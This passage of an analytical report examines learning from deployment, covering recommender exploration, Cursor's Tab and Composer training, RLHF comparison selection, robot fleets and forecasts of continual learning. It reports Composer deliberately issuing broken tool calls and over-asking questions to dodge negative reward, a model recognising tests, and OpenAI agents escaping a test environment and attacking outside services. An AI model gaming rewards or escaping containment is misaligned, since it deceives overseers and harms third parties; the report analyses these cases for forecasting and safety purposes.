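Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. Each group got 5% of the users and 5% of the videos, and its users could see only its own videos. All videos from one creator went into the same group. This split keeps the ratio of users to videos the same as in a full launch and prevents videos that succeed through exploration from helping the control group.

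The exploring group's feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and the usual system filled the rest. A video would collect more views while it held a reserved place, so the researchers made it ineligible for one after a fixed number of positive interactions and counted only what came afterwards. They then compared how many videos in each group passed various thresholds.

| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
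|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase was about as large for huge hits as for moderately popular videos, so the reserved places did more than give weak videos a brief audience. The gap in the seven-day counts also widened over time. Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploring group were producing more videos that became popular.

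These figures count videos and don't measure whether viewers were satisfied. To link the number of videos to satisfaction, the researchers ran a separate four-week test that hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in one group. Different users lost different videos, so no video disappeared from the platform. The daily number of users who had a satisfying experience, as estimated by a model of survey answers, fell. The drop was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden, and it grew over the four weeks.

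Su and colleagues infer from this that a larger selection would raise satisfaction. Their experiment removed videos, so the inference assumes that adding them through exploration would have the opposite effect. Random removal also takes away established favourites, which differ from the unknown videos that exploration adds, although the even gains across the table partly answer that objection. The researchers warn that the roughly linear relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

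In another test, they trained one ranking model on data from users who received exploration and another on data from users who did not, then served both with exploration switched off. The model trained on exploratory data made less uncertain predictions and satisfied users better, and its lead grew over three months. People can therefore benefit from exploration that other users received, which the argument from scale depends on.

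### Exploration inside a ranking model

Reserved places are a blunt tool, because they treat all new videos alike. Su and colleagues also tried a neural linear bandit, which is a form of Thompson sampling for systems built on neural networks. The ranking model turns each pairing of user and video into a list of 128 numbers, φ, and predicts from it whether the user will watch most of the video. The bandit adds a measure of how unfamiliar the pairing is:

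variance of the prediction = σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over past showings, plus a tiny constant, and σ² scales the randomness. The variance is small when many past showings had similar features and large when few did. The system draws a random score for each candidate, centred on the usual prediction with this variance, and ranks the candidates by these scores.

If a prediction depends on a single feature of size 1, and σ² is 10, the value the researchers chose, then after 1,000 showings the variance is 0.01. The standard deviation is therefore 0.1 on the model's internal scale (the logarithm of the odds). For a video with a predicted 30% chance of completion, the draw will usually fall between 28% and 32%. After only ten showings the standard deviation is 1, and the draw will usually fall between 14% and 54%. The draws therefore occasionally move a rarely shown video up the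 list but leave frequently shown videos in place.

The system updates Σ throughout training but inverts it only once per training run, because inverting a matrix for every sample would be too slow. Until the next run, all users therefore receive draws based on the same Σ, as in parallel Thompson sampling.

In a six-week test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, the bandit raised positive interactions with videos up to an hour old by 1.49% and videos up to three days old by 2.55%. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. The gain appeared even though this was an ordinary A/B test, which tends to hide the benefits of exploration. Su and colleagues suggest this happened because users discovered new interests and like fresh videos on this kind of service.

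The bandit, a gentler method, widened the selection far less than the reserved places did, even on a service with billions of users. When the researchers split the catalogue again, the bandit increased the number of videos passing 100 interactions within a week by 5.33%, compared with 119.4% for the reserved places. For videos passing 1,000 interactions, the increases were 5.66% and 58.5%.

### Facebook Watch's four groups

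*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured the losses and the gains from exploration separately on Facebook Watch, a video service that had more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers in 2020. The system looks for creators whom a user doesn't know but might like. It follows the links between users and the creators they watch, removes creators whom the user already knows or whose videos are low quality, and chooses among the rest by Thompson sampling. It keeps separate counts of successes and failures for each user.

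The four-week test varied two things independently. Some users received exploratory videos, which made up roughly 6% of what they saw, and others received none. Some got recommendations from a model trained on the results of exploration, and others from a model trained without them. The researchers removed some ordinary data from the first model's training set so that both models trained on the same amount of data.

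Besides engagement, they counted "strong connections", cases where a user engages with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain period. They kept both numbers confidential. The table compares three groups with users who had neither exploratory videos nor the model trained on those videos.

| What users received | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
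| Improved model only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

The 0.53% loss came from showing users less certain recommendations. If the exploratory videos account for all of it, they earned about 9% less engagement than the videos they replaced. The 0.28% gain is the benefit of the resulting data to people who do no exploring themselves.

If only a tenth of users explored, the average loss across all users would be 0.053%. If their data still produced the full 0.28% gain, that gain would far exceed the loss. But the test did not vary the amount of exploratory data, so it cannot show how much of the gain would remain.

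The results for strong connections support the argument from scale much less, because other people's data did not replace showing each user some videos by unfamiliar creators. Users who received only the improved model formed no more strong connections, although the model had learned from other people's exploration. Users who received only the exploratory videos formed only slightly more. The large increase occurred only among users who received both, presumably because the improved model could keep recommending creators they had just discovered.

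Recommenders that learn from live feedback do not necessarily optimize for long-term value. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, point out that two more recent systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, in effect learn to match the platform's own ranking model. They attribute the general difficulty of optimizing for long-term value to sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, demanding infrastructure and the limits of testing on old records. Their own experiments used recorded music sessions, not live users.

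### The policy gradient behind Cursor's suggestions

Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, learns by a policy-gradient method. The model gives every possible action a probability, including the action of suggesting nothing, and picks one at random accordingly. Training then makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and actions that earned a negative reward less likely. Jain gives the underlying formula:

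∇J(θ) = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

The left side is the direction to change the model's weights, θ, to raise the average reward, J, fastest. On the right, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the action, π is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. Cursor can estimate the right side because it records what the model suggested, how likely the model was to suggest it, and whether the programmer accepted it.

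Cursor's rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one set the threshold for making a suggestion at a 25% chance of acceptance. In general, rewards of 1 − c and −c set the threshold at c. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would produce an assistant that made fewer suggestions, aiming for those with at least a 40% chance of acceptance.

The formula holds only if the current model chose the actions. After each update, the old records come from an earlier model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one and collect fresh results. For this reason, it releases a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a model every few months.

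All the exploration comes from the model's own random choices, and this has a consequence for rare actions. Suppose the model shows a certain suggestion with probability q, programmers would accept it with probability p, and a single adjustable number (again the logarithm of the odds) controls q. The average update to that number is then proportional to

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

With p at 40%, this is 0.0375 when the model shows the suggestion half the time and 0.0015 when it shows it 1% of the time. A good but rare suggestion therefore becomes more common only slowly. With a fixed step size, one that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many updates to become common. Having more users makes the estimate of each update more accurate but doesn't make the update larger. The isolated case exaggerates the delay somewhat, since similar suggestions share weights and a developer with better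 estimates can take bigger steps.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

That is a real improvement, but mainly in learning when to stay silent, which the system could learn from suggestions it was already showing. The totals do not show whether it also found good suggestions that the old model had wrongly held back, a mistake that only exploration can correct. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain reports neither an exploration rate nor a comparison that would isolate the effect of exploring.

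### A coding agent updated every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current version. The company converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

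A/B tests of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. The figures compare whole versions, so they don't isolate the effect of exploration. Facebook Watch could remove exploratory videos from a training set because it knew which ones they were. A language model's responses are all partly random, so no subset of them is purely exploratory. A developer could instead give some users more random responses and others less random ones, then compare models trained on equal amounts of data from each group.

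Jackson and colleagues say that their rewards are noisy and progress requires large batches, which favours a popular product. They also want the data to come from the version in training, because learning from an older version's records makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Frequent updates solve this second problem, but a larger audience would not. At present most users react within an hour, but the company expects agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result, which would give it fewer but clearer signals.

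### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer's training also rewarded unintended behaviour. When the agent needs to read a file or run a command, it issues a "tool call" in a set format. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so the agent could avoid a negative reward by issuing a broken call on a task it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the agent succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training makes honest attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls become more common. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to produce them deliberately. Counting broken calls as failures fixed the problem.

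The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the code the agent edited, so it could avoid losing reward for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions, and the agent edited less and less. Engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Both exploits earn zero, as Tab does when it makes no suggestion. Tab was designed to have that option because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none, but in Composer it let the agent score better by doing less of its job. More data would not have corrected either exploit, just as it would not have corrected the user ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

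Jackson and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in live users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. They argue that each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That argument depends heavily on the reward capturing what users want. A user has good reason to object to an agent that stops editing, but may not notice an error hidden in code that seems to run, and the simulated customers who thanked an assistant after a failure did not complain. Engineers caught the problem with clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, which was separate from the reward.

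Live learning is also only part of how Cursor trains its agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. In these sessions, the agent tries several solutions to the same problem, and failed attempts harm nobody. Both the average solution and the best of several attempts improved during training, which suggests that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as to choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. Unwanted behaviour appeared in simulation too. At one stage, the model left long passages of reasoning in code comments.

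### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A system can also learn more from each departure by choosing it carefully. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests this on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard "offline" method collects all the comparisons from the starting model before this training begins.

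The new algorithm works in batches of 64 prompts:

1. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers with some randomness.
2. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, which started from different random weights and so tend to disagree where data are scarce. Each predicts which answer in a pair a rater would prefer.
3. The algorithm asks for a comparison of the pair on which these predictions vary most.
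4. It updates the reward model and the language model, then moves on to the next batch.

One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. A rater's choice between "positive" and "Neutral.", the pair of answers with the most variation, shows which answer is right, but a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", the pair with the least, shows almost nothing.

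The training signal for each answer is its predicted chance of winning the comparison minus one half. With earlier methods of continual updating, performance improved for a while and then collapsed, but Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented this.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from more frequent updates, since 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 allow about 300 of them. Versions that updated repeatedly but did not choose informative pairs also did much better than the offline method, though not as well as the full algorithm.

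Exploration can waste comparisons when it targets the wrong kind of uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer and two poor ones. An existing method favours the poor answers because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one, but then compares them with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. In the worst case, this can continue for an exponentially long time.

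The study's best-known figure, a thousandfold gain, is a projection that one million comparisons chosen by the algorithm would do as much as a billion under the offline method. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, and a billion comparisons is 5,000 times that number. The projection is also sensitive to the slope of the fitted curves. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold gain at a million implies that the number of comparisons the offline method needs grows as roughly the 2.2 power of the number the algorithm needs. If the true power were 1.5, the gain at a million would be about seventyfold.

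A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the comparisons in place of human raters. It had learned from real people's choices and was much larger than the nine-billion-parameter model in training. The same reward model then judged the finished models on new prompts. If its preferences differ consistently from people's, the algorithm would learn the difference faster, and this would be scored as progress. The study also measures the quality of the final model but not the burden on raters during training. Real users might mind receiving pairs of answers chosen because the system is unsure about them.

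### Robot fleets

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single model on the pooled experience of 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea, made juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. Four hours of practice yielded about 60 robot-hours of data. A central computer updated the model using all their attempts and regularly sent the new version back to the robots.

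The average score over eight tasks rose from 0.88 before this practice to 0.95 after it. A model that had only imitated human demonstrations scored 0.76. The four tasks that take several minutes improved most, from 0.79 to 0.91. Scores on those tasks give credit for each completed step, and half credit for a step that needed a second try or came out slightly flawed, so 0.91 is not the share of drinks the robots finished.

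Random departures at every step work worst when the reward comes only at the end, as it did in the long tasks. The robots had an advantage over the agents in the chain example because they had already learned from demonstrations and earlier attempts, and people took over when something went wrong. The learning method aimed for the better outcomes among recorded actions but became more pessimistic when its estimates were uncertain, and it did not seek out uncertain actions.

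*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) varied the number of robots, which Wang and colleagues did not, using fleets of up to 96. After training with expert help, the robots learned from their own attempts, while people only reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. When a robot failed, the system took a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end of its recording, searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments.

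Practice with 96 robots raised success at packing phones from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120). The tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines. Larger fleets generally did better, which directly supports pooling. But each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more hours of data. The comparison therefore cannot show whether 96 robots learn more than one robot would in 96 times as long.

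The method copies only actions that have already succeeded somewhere in the fleet. A robot that packs phones correctly four times out of five supplies plenty of these, but if every robot failed at a task, the method would have nothing to copy.

### How small the departures were, and what happened to rare harms

Only some of these designs can attribute a gain to exploration, and none of the live systems clearly relied on tiny departures.

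| System | Main reported gain | Departures from the default | Does the design isolate exploration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video service (Su and colleagues) | About 50% more videos reached a large audience | Whole unfamiliar videos in reserved places | Yes for the selection of videos, indirectly for satisfaction |
| Facebook Watch (Mahajan and colleagues) | 3.50% more strong connections | Whole unfamiliar videos, about 6% of those shown | Yes |
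| Cursor Tab (Jain) | 28% higher acceptance rate | The model's random choices, at an unpublished rate | No |
| Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | 2.28% more edits kept | The model's random choices, at an unpublished rate | No |
| Simulated raters (Asghari and colleagues) | Ten times fewer comparisons | Pairs of answers that differ in informative ways | Yes, but without users |
| 16 robots (Wang and colleagues) | Score up from 0.88 to 0.95 | The robots' own variation and human takeovers | No |
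| Up to 96 robots (*Learning from Fleet Experience*) | Success up from 79.2% to 98.3% | The robots' own variation | No, but it varies the size of the fleet |

If scale made up for caution, a service with more than a billion viewers ought to manage with far less exploration than 6%. It may not, because each viewer's taste must be learned partly on its own and because a larger service has more to explore. Suppose two billion people watch 50 videos a day each, and a catalogue of a billion videos needs 100 trial views per video. At an exploration rate of 6%, the trials would take about 17 days. At 0.06%, they would take more than four and a half years, by which time most of the videos would be out of date.

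These platforms can make full-sized departures because a dull video wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time. A coding agent that runs commands, or a robot that handles hot water and knives, can do more serious damage. Yet all the published gains are averages of common outcomes, such as engagement, accepted code or completed tasks, and none measures how often rare, severe harm occurs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

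Most of the tests were also too small to measure such a rate. Even if the phone-packing robots had succeeded in all 120 trials, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates above 2.5%. If the short-video service has two billion users, the 0.3% who received the neural linear bandit numbered six million. A harm that affected one user in a million during the test would have produced about six cases per group, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the rate.

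Composer's fast cycle leaves even less time. If a session uses 100,000 tokens on average, five billion tokens come from 50,000 sessions. Even if none of those sessions caused serious harm, that would show only that the version causes it less than about once in 17,000 sessions.

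## What this means for forecasts of learning from deployment

The live systems described so far got better at tasks they already did, such as suggesting code or packing phones. But some forecasters expect experience gained in use to become the main source of progress in AI, ahead of anything developers do before release.

### The forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel places this change at the end of 2027. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines an agent that works alongside a person for a week and then receives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the underlying model absorbs what the agent learned that week, so all its users benefit. Each round extends the model's skills into neighboring areas.

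His main reason is that many skills can't be practised repeatedly in training. Current training works best when a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting point, as they can with a software project. Patel calls such tasks "grindable". Ordering from a shop's website is hard to grind because the shop will block a thousand bots, even though the result is easy to check. He thinks this partly explains why models have been slow to master ordinary computer use. Building a company or winning a court case can take years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times. He also estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, which at present does little to improve the models.

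Patel describes a scenario but doesn't say how likely it is. In June 2025, his median date for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does was 2032, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers that also collects published forecasts. The two dates are compatible, since most of a model's improvement could come from use long before it learns as quickly as a new employee.

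Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay to Sutton's 2019 argument that systems which learn for themselves eventually beat those built on human insight, given enough computing power. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes this experience as the systems' own interactions and observations. That includes far more than deployment. The Go program AlphaGo learned from games it played before its famous match, and its developers kept it fixed while it competed, as Behdin and colleagues point out. Silver and Sutton could therefore be right even if nearly all the experience came from simulators.

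People at the laboratories have been optimistic too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in mid-2025 that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, was probably easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted in December 2025 that someone would solve it satisfactorily in 2026. At Microsoft Research, Dong and colleagues expect learning from deployment to become essential to the next stage of language models.

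The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its early dates on different reasoning. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the leading model's weights change daily by early 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave even odds in June 2025 that Patel's 2032 milestone would arrive by the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI can do the programming, research will speed up and produce flexible learning along the way. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, the group added forecasting methods based on uplift and revenue, again for coding automation. Evidence that models learn little from deployment would therefore give the group only a weak reason to change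 its dates.

Five of the survey's seven respondents gave less than an even chance that agents which learn continually will be widespread within three years. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's jobs would be such an agent. The organisers call the survey low-effort, and with so few answers it can show only that informed people disagree.

In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Learning on the job might help close that gap, but the test doesn't show that it would.

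### Frozen weights, long contexts and simulators

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that freezing matters because users get the same model that the testers examined. If the weights change during use, the test results no longer apply. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to help exploit a security flaw, and the user objects that the work is legitimate. Most such users are telling the truth, so an assistant that learns from satisfied users will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Learning a new skill also changes the weights that produce refusals. Constant testing doesn't fully solve this, because the model may learn to recognise tests.

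Malicious users could also teach a model bad behaviour, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system isn't safe either, because the world changes until the system fails or somebody steps in. They recommend monitoring the model continuously and keeping an older version to fall back on.

The objection is weaker against learning in rounds, since each version stays fixed while it serves users and the developer can test it before release. But testing then limits how often the developer can update the model. If a thorough safety test takes three weeks, a developer can complete about 17 rounds a year, even if training takes only five hours.

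Other doubters think the weights hardly need to change, because a model can store what it learns in notes and in its context, the text it is currently working with. In February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that this would be good enough within the year. He argued that a lesson trained into one model's weights would have to be trained again into its successor a few months later. The writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 looks through a user's earlier projects and carries over what it finds, such as a data-preparation step that had caused trouble two months before.

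Patel objects that memory runs out. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, each token (a word or piece of a word) held in context takes up about 35 million times as much storage as a token of training data adds to the weights. In Dong and colleagues' game experiments, lessons held in context improved the model's results until the gains levelled off. Training those lessons into the weights then produced better results than context alone. Each round trained on at most 6,400 game records, far fewer than a large service collects in an hour, though the models were small.

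Context is well suited to learning things specific to one user or company, which pooling handles worst. But a lesson kept in one company's notes reaches nobody else unless someone copies it, so this kind of learning doesn't benefit from having millions of other users.

Simulated environments are a more direct alternative to deployment. A thousand simulated tasks with a thousand attempts each supply a million trials. A live service with an exploration rate of 0.1% would need a billion interactions to match that, and in a simulator no customer is affected by the failures. Patel concedes that computer use will improve quickly once AI can build faithful copies of common applications. Robotics offers a precedent. Behdin and colleagues cite a method that cut the real attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. But they point out that robots wear out and conditions change after training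 ends, so a better starting point doesn't remove the need to learn afterwards.

Patel suggests combining the two sources. A model would use computing power to build a simulation of the work it has just seen, then practise in it. He calls this "dreaming". EfficientZero, a system for playing Atari games, already rehearses dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Patel considers the idea speculative, because an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

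### A simple account for forecasters

A forecaster can estimate how much a service learns from exploration by counting trials. Suppose the service handles N interactions in each round and explores at rate ε. It divides its exploratory trials among C types of task and K alternatives for each type. Each combination of task type and alternative is a cell, and the number of trials per cell in one round is

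m = εN / (CK)

Correlation between results reduces what these trials are worth. If ρ is the correlation between results in the same cell and round, and the service completes R rounds a year, the effective number of trials per cell in a year is

E = R × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The service can then reliably detect a gap between two options as small as about 4σ/√E, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. This formula is the earlier rule for comparing two options, solved for the gap.

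Take a billion interactions in one round, an exploration rate of 0.1%, 1,000 task types and 10 alternatives. The million exploratory trials leave 100 per cell. With σ at 0.5, they can detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points. Ten times as many users would sharpen this by a factor of 3.2 if their results were independent, and by less if they were not:

| Interactions in the round | Trials per cell | Detectable gap, independent results | Detectable gap, ρ = 0.001 |
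|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 20 points | 21 points |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |

In the last column, the gap after a single round is at least 6.3 points, however many users take part. More rounds reduce it further if each brings new conditions and the question stays the same. Twelve rounds of a billion interactions would reduce the gap from 21 points to about 6. Splitting the same year's traffic into shorter rounds adds no trials, since N shrinks as R grows, but it lets the service act on results sooner.

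The value of ρ should cover only the variation that remains when the service compares alternatives on the same day.

Real traffic is also uneven. Suppose the second most common task type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on down to the thousandth. The most common type then gets about 13,400 trials per cell, enough to detect a gap as small as 1.7 points, while the rarest gets 13, so only gaps of about 55 points or more would be detectable. Learning from deployment would make a model much better at popular tasks but change it little at unusual ones, where experience would be most valuable.

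The most important term in the formula is how far lessons transfer between tasks. If what the model learns about one task type applies to a hundred others, the 1,000 types behave like 10, and each cell has 10,000 trials. That improves precision as much as a hundredfold increase in traffic would. Patel's scenario depends on such transfer, since he expects each round to extend the model's skills into neighbouring areas.

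He also hopes to learn more from each trial. A thumbs up shows only whether a week's work was good, but the model that did the work has a week's worth of context. In the method he favours, on-policy self-distillation, the base model learns to make the same predictions as the experienced model, which has all that context. The base model therefore gets guidance on every word instead of one signal for the whole week. If one trial then provided as much information as a hundred ratings, the formula's 100 trials would count as 10,000. But the guidance comes from the model itself, so if the experienced model has drawn the wrong lesson, the base model learns that mistake in the same detail.

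The formula leaves out biased feedback and the extra rounds needed when one discovery has to come before the next.

### Which term binds in different kinds of work

The same formula gives very different results for different kinds of work. The figures for code completion use Cursor's published traffic, and the other inputs are illustrative guesses. Every calculation uses σ = 0.5.

| Work | Assumptions | Effective trials per cell in a year | Detectable gap |
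|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 400 million requests a day, ε = 0.1%, 10,000 cells | 14,600 | 1.7 points |
| Week-long agent projects | 1 million projects a week, ε = 1%, 10,000 cells | 52 | 28 points |
| Medical advice | 10 million consultations a month, ε = 0.001%, 200 cells | 6 | Over 80 points |
| Trading strategies | Unlimited accounts, weekly results, ρ = 0.1 | 520 | 9 points |

For code completion, the number of cells, meaning the many situations the service might distinguish, is what limits learning. The service has more rounds than it needs but too few trials in each cell.

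Ride-hailing has some of the same advantages. Behdin and colleagues describe a system Lyft introduced in 2021 that learns from live results how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft reported better pickup times and more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. But each match moves a driver and so changes the next set of choices, so neighbouring trips aren't independent. Lyft tested the system by switching between methods over time before launching the new one everywhere.

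For week-long projects, learning is limited by both the number of trials per cell and the number of rounds. A million projects yield a million verdicts a week, whereas Cursor's completion system handles a million requests every four minutes. Each round also takes at least a week, or months if the quality of the work shows only later. The verdict also doesn't show which of the agent's many decisions mattered. Patel's forecast centres on this kind of work, where scale helps least, so it depends on models that learn a great deal from a few examples.

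In medicine, the permitted exploration rate is the first limit on learning. At one departure in 100,000 consultations, ten million patients a month would yield 100 trials a month, or one for every two cells. A clinic could learn more by concentrating on one question. If all 1,200 of the year's trials compared the same two treatments, 600 patients would receive each, enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. This would be an ordinary clinical trial, with a stated question and patients who can agree to take part. The size of the service makes recruitment easier, but doctors still have to choose the question.

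In finance, correlation limits the number of effective trials, because a million accounts that try the same trading rule in the same week mostly experience the same market. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as at most ten independent accounts, so a year gives at most 520 effective trials per cell. Even that limit is too high if a downturn lasts for months, because successive weeks then resemble one another too.

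In computer security, both the permitted actions and the number of rounds limit what an agent can learn from deployment. An agent that defends a network is not allowed to try dangerous actions freely, and old results become less useful as attackers change their methods. A serious incident can also stop further rounds.

### How one incident can stop learning everywhere

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how this can happen. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable of severe cyberattacks.

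OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The pause also covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

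The paused work was training before release, so the episode is not direct evidence about learning from live users. But a model that learned from its users would also share its training system, weights and security weaknesses across the whole service, so a fault found in one place would be a reason to stop updates for everybody.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. Together, the two pauses took up about 25 days. A service with five-hour rounds would lose 120 rounds in that time, or about 7% of a year's total.

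Restrictions can remain after a training pause ends. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the models could try fewer things than before. OpenAI's new monitoring system also adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. A developer with a fixed budget would have to run about a sixth fewer trials to pay for it.

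Pauses could become a limit on scale in their own right. Suppose a service runs n exploratory trials a day, each trial has probability q of causing an incident that halts exploration, and each halt lasts L days. The average number of trials a day is then

n / (1 + nqL)

However many trials a service attempts, the average number it completes per day can't exceed 1/(qL), where q is the probability that a trial causes an incident and L is the number of days trials are paused after each incident. If one trial in 100 million causes an incident and each pause lasts 14 days, the limit is about 7.1 million trials a day. A service that attempts 400,000 a day loses about 5% of them to pauses. A service that attempts 40 million a day loses about 85%, so it completes only 16 times as many trials despite attempting 100 times as many.

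This calculation assumes that incidents never become rarer, but the developer can repair the cause during each pause. OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. If each repair halves q, the ceiling doubles. Forecasters should therefore watch whether incidents per trial fall faster than the number of trials grows.

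### What would raise or lower the forecasts

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that isolates the effect of learning from deployment. A developer could train two versions of an agent with the same computing power, one on deployment records and one on simulated tasks, then test both on real week-long projects that neither had seen. About 1,600 projects per version would be enough to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in success rate. A clear lead for the version trained on deployment records would be the best available support for Patel's forecast. If the other version did as well, deployment would be unlikely to become the main source of improvement by the end of 2027.

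Evidence that lessons transfer between types of task should raise forecasts most for slow and varied work. A developer could train a model on lessons from 900 types of task and measure the gain on 100 others. If the gain on those 100 were nearly as large as on the first 900, the number of cells would matter much less than the formula implies.

Tests like Epoch AI's could follow the same models over time. A model might fail the employee standard on its first day and meet it after two months at the organisation. If notes and a long context accounted for the whole improvement, that would support Mowshowitz's view, and a large population of users would have contributed little. Further improvement when the model's weights changed, without loss of its other skills, would support Patel's view.

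Some apparent successes are weak evidence. Rising user approval should count for little if independent experts saw no improvement when they judged the work without knowing which version had produced it. A higher acceptance rate for short code suggestions would be little evidence of progress on projects that last a week, because different terms of the formula limit the two kinds of work.

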